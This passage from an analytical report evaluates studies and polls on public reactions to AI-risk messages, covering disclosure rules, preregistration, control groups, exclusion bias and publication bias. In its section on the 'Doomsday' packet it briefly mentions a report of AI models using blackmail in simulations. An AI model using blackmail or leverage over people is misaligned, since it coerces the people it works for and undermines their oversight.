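AAPOR doesn't judge the quality of the methods that members disclose. A member can put a loaded question to a poor panel as long as it discloses both. The rules also do little about selective reporting, because members must disclose question wording only for the results they report. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which sets these rules, requires pollsters to keep a client's findings confidential unless the client authorises their release. YouGov's *Methodology* says that clients decide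 whether and how to publish their data. If a sponsor commissioned four polls and published one, a pollster who revealed the other three without permission would break the code.

The code is stricter about what pollsters do publish. It reserves the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from human respondents, so a sponsor couldn't use them for simulated voters under the code. Pollsters who use opt-in samples may report a measure of precision only if they describe the model behind it and its assumptions in detail. The AI Policy Institute's June toplines don't include that description.

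It is hard to establish which pollsters that ask about AI belong to the initiative. In a 2025 report, NORC, which runs the AP-NORC polls, said it was taking part. Ipsos (2015) announced that its American public affairs division had joined as a charter member, and Change Research, which polls for campaigns and advocacy groups, joined in 2020, but either may have left since. It is unknown whether AIPI, the Seismic Foundation, Blue Rose Research and Engagious are members.

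### Whether extinction headlines distract from present harms

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract from harms AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would see different content in a similar style.

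The extinction headlines slightly strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of present harms were less consistent:

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI can cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| How likely they are (1–10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
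| How large their impact would be (1–10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

The second experiment alone could have supported either side. People who read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, which looks like distraction, but they also thought those harms were more likely. Both effects almost disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with 4,800 new people. The published P-value for the last figure in the table implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so any loss of concern about impact in the third experiment was probably small.

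Hoes and Gilardi's preregistrations list 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and their article evaluates one that appears in all three plans. If all 69 predicted effects were zero, a 5% threshold would still produce about three or four false positives on average. They therefore adjusted their P-values for the number of tests, and the fall of 0.42 then narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted P-value of 0.051. Anyone can read the plans to see what else they intended to test, and can download the data.

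But the plans didn't prevent a poorly worded question. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, which mixes a prediction with a judgement about what is possible. They decided afterwards that the question might conflate likelihood with impact, and added separate questions to the second experiment.

The ratings also don't fully test distraction, because respondents didn't have to choose between the risks and could call all of them serious. Critics are often more worried about the limited time and money of governments and journalists, which an online survey can't measure. Still, this is the most carefully documented test of an AI risk message discussed so far, and its results make it unlikely that a few headlines about extinction cause ordinary readers to stop caring about bias or misinformation.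 The source of the experiments' funding is unknown.

### The "Doomsday" packet

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, researchers at New York University and Boston University tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. They found little sign that it does. To check that their survey could detect a change at all, they also included a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published pieces, among them an interview with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and a report on AI models that used blackmail in simulations.

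Ninety-seven people were left in the Doomsday group after exclusions. The researchers compared their answers before and after reading by calculating Bayes factors:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if views changed / probability of the data if they didn't

The factor was about 147,000 for a more negative view of AI's effect on society and 37 for lower confidence in safety testing. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the subject of much of the packet.

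The finding about society is fairly convincing because participants answered the same question before and after reading the packet. The finding about safety testing is weaker because the researchers, to avoid repetition, used a different set of questions afterwards, and everyone saw the two sets in the same order. If the second set tended to produce more sceptical answers, confidence would have seemed to fall whatever people had read. The questions on loss of control had the same problem, which could have hidden a real increase in worry.

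The researchers had the data to fix this. Another 718 people had read one of the four other packets and answered the same two sets of questions. Subtracting their average change from the Doomsday group's would largely have removed the difference between the sets. The researchers published their data and code, so anyone can still do the calculation.

They also excluded people who failed a reading test in the packet, which can bias an experiment. The Doomsday group lost only 3 of 100 people, but the group that read about language models in non-human terms lost 38 of 200, and the group that read the human-sounding version lost 25 of 200. The possible bias matters more for the main comparison than for the Doomsday result.

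The researchers recruited participants through Prolific and received funding from the US National Science Foundation and the South Korean science ministry. It is unknown whether they preregistered the study.

### Two mock news articles

An experiment published in the journal *Science Communication* in 2025 compared a warning about AI with an optimistic message. In May 2024, the researchers surveyed Americans through Forthright, an online panel that isn't a probability sample, using money from the provost's office at Georgia State University. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. Two randomly chosen groups then read a mock news article of just over 400 words, one about AI's benefits and the other about its risks. These were the effects on seven-point scales, compared with the control group:

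| Outcome | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected impact of AI on jobs, health care and other areas | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear effect | +0.21 |

The article on risks made people much more pessimistic about AI but only slightly more supportive of regulation. An advocacy group that measured only pessimism would overestimate how much the article helped its cause.

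The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses, including one that the article on benefits would reduce support for regulation, which it didn't. Without a public plan, they could have left that prediction out and nobody would have known.

Preregistration and peer review did not fix a more serious problem. The researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the page with the article. This rule couldn't remove anyone from the control group, which had no article to read. The final groups contained 1,330 people in the control condition, 829 who had read about benefits and 877 who had read about risks, so each article group was over a third smaller than the control group. The researchers may have planned a larger control group. But if the groups started out equal and the rule caused the difference, the people who remained in the article groups were probably more patient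 or more interested in AI than the control group, even before reading the article.

Comparing the two articles with each other is safer, since the same rule applied to both. Their readers differed by 1.2 points on AI's expected impact, and a few extra skimmers in one group seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The published text also gives the same pair of effects, +0.24 and −0.67, with the same P-values, for two different questions, one about support for developing AI and the other about whether its benefits outweigh its risks. This looks more like a copying error that the reviewers missed than a coincidence.

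### How the tests compare

The table below shows which safeguards each test used. "Unknown" means that no available documentation shows whether the test used that safeguard. Many of the unknowns for preregistration probably mean "no", because organisations that preregister a study usually say so.

| Test | Random assignment | Control group | Full wording | Open data | Preregistered | Peer-reviewed |
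|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Claimed, but not visible in the results | No | Yes | Tables only | Unknown | Unknown |
| Trippenbach and colleagues, 2025 | Only of which messages appeared together | No | Messages, yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown (preprint) |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Questions, but only one video script | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
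| Engagious, 2026 | No | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Probably | Small placebo group | Arguments, yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hoes and Gilardi, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026 | Yes | Not used for the Doomsday result | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| *Science Communication* experiment, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes |

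The academic experiments do better on random assignment and control groups, so they give better evidence about how a message changes people's views. But counting how many of the six safeguards each test has would be a poor way to rank them. AIPI was mainly measuring how many voters hold a view, which doesn't require a control group. The *Science Communication* experiment has at least five of the safeguards, but its exclusion rule may have distorted its main results.

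Academic authorship also doesn't guarantee a strong design. Kestin and Soares wrote up their Harvard survey as a research paper, but it had no control group, so it is closer to the sponsors' tests than to the experiments.

### Whether academic work is better

Journals select results too. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, followed 221 survey experiments from an American research programme that kept a record of every study, so they could identify the ones that were never published. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those that found nothing, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Much of the selection therefore happened before any editor saw a manuscript, when researchers gave up on disappointing results.

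A gap of that size can mislead readers. If half of all AI messages work, and researchers publish 60% of the successes and 20% of the failures, then 100 studies will produce 30 published successes and 10 published failures. A reader of those 40 studies will conclude that three-quarters of messages work.

The same three researchers later compared published political science articles with the questionnaires behind them. About 30% of the articles left out experimental conditions, about 60% left out outcomes, and roughly 80% left out at least one of the two. The Chamber's pollster published five "key highlights" from his survey, and many academics seem to have been similarly selective in peer-reviewed articles. Preregistration makes such omissions easier to detect, but it doesn't force anyone to publish.

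Academics often use the same kind of sample as sponsors, and sometimes a less representative one. In the anthropomorphism study, 61% of participants were under 40 and only 7% were over 60, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 43% to 26%, including those who leaned towards each party. AIPI, by contrast, weighted its respondents to resemble likely voters. An unrepresentative sample matters less for an experiment than for a poll, because treatment effects often carry over from one sample to another. Still, a campaign aimed at older conservatives would learn little about its audience from the anthropomorphism study.

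Academic researchers may also test texts quite unlike anything a campaign would use. Participants read the Doomsday packet in a session that took 38 minutes on average and paid $16.50, and they took a reading test after each article. Few voters will give a warning about AI that much attention. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines are closer to what people see while scrolling, though software wrote them in the style of one newspaper. Sponsors have the advantage of being able to test the exact advertisement they plan to run.

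Peer review is also slow compared with AI news. Hoes and Gilardi finished their fieldwork in June 2024, and their article appeared ten months later, in April 2025. Engagious had to rewrite its script between July and August 2026 because of one incident. A peer-reviewed study of the July script might have appeared the following spring, when the script was no longer in use. Review is most worth waiting for in research on how people respond to warnings in general, which goes out of date more slowly.

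Universities can publish polls without waiting for a journal. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,320 adults on its probability panel in June and July 2026, and in its toplines it reported the field dates, the design effect (1.67) and the share of the previous wave's respondents who took part again (93%). These disclosures didn't require peer review, and a sponsor could make the same ones on the day it released a poll.

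### What sponsors could adopt cheaply

Preregistration takes a sponsor a few hours, and public registries such as the Open Science Framework are free. For a message test, a page or two would be enough to list every message and question, the number of respondents, the exclusion rule, the main outcome and the date by which the sponsor will publish everything. The main drawback for the sponsor is that it can no longer choose its headline after seeing the results. A group that had been releasing the best of four similar polls would lose about two points of apparent support.

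A control group often costs little. Wilson paid about $1.57 per person for his three-minute test, so 500 extra people would cost roughly $800. Long reading tasks cost far more. Paying the anthropomorphism study's 900 participants $16.50 each would cost nearly $15,000.

Joining AAPOR's initiative would take about a month and some staff time. The sponsor would then have to disclose who paid for each poll and exactly what respondents read.

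Publishing the messages that failed is harder for a campaign, because opponents could learn from them. AAPOR's code lets researchers hold back their data for up to a year, which suggests a compromise. A campaign could release its questions and main results immediately, then add the individual answers and losing messages once its advertising had finished. A sponsor shouldn't hold back the wording that long if it is citing the poll in a current debate, because legislators need it before they vote.

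Sponsors could also copy the most useful part of peer review without the delay, by asking an outside expert to criticise the questionnaire before fieldwork begins. The review might take a few days. The best choice would be someone who disagrees with the sponsor, as Dean Ball did when he helped write AIPI's last poll on SB 1047. The sponsor could publish the reviewer's objections with the results, including any it decided to ignore.
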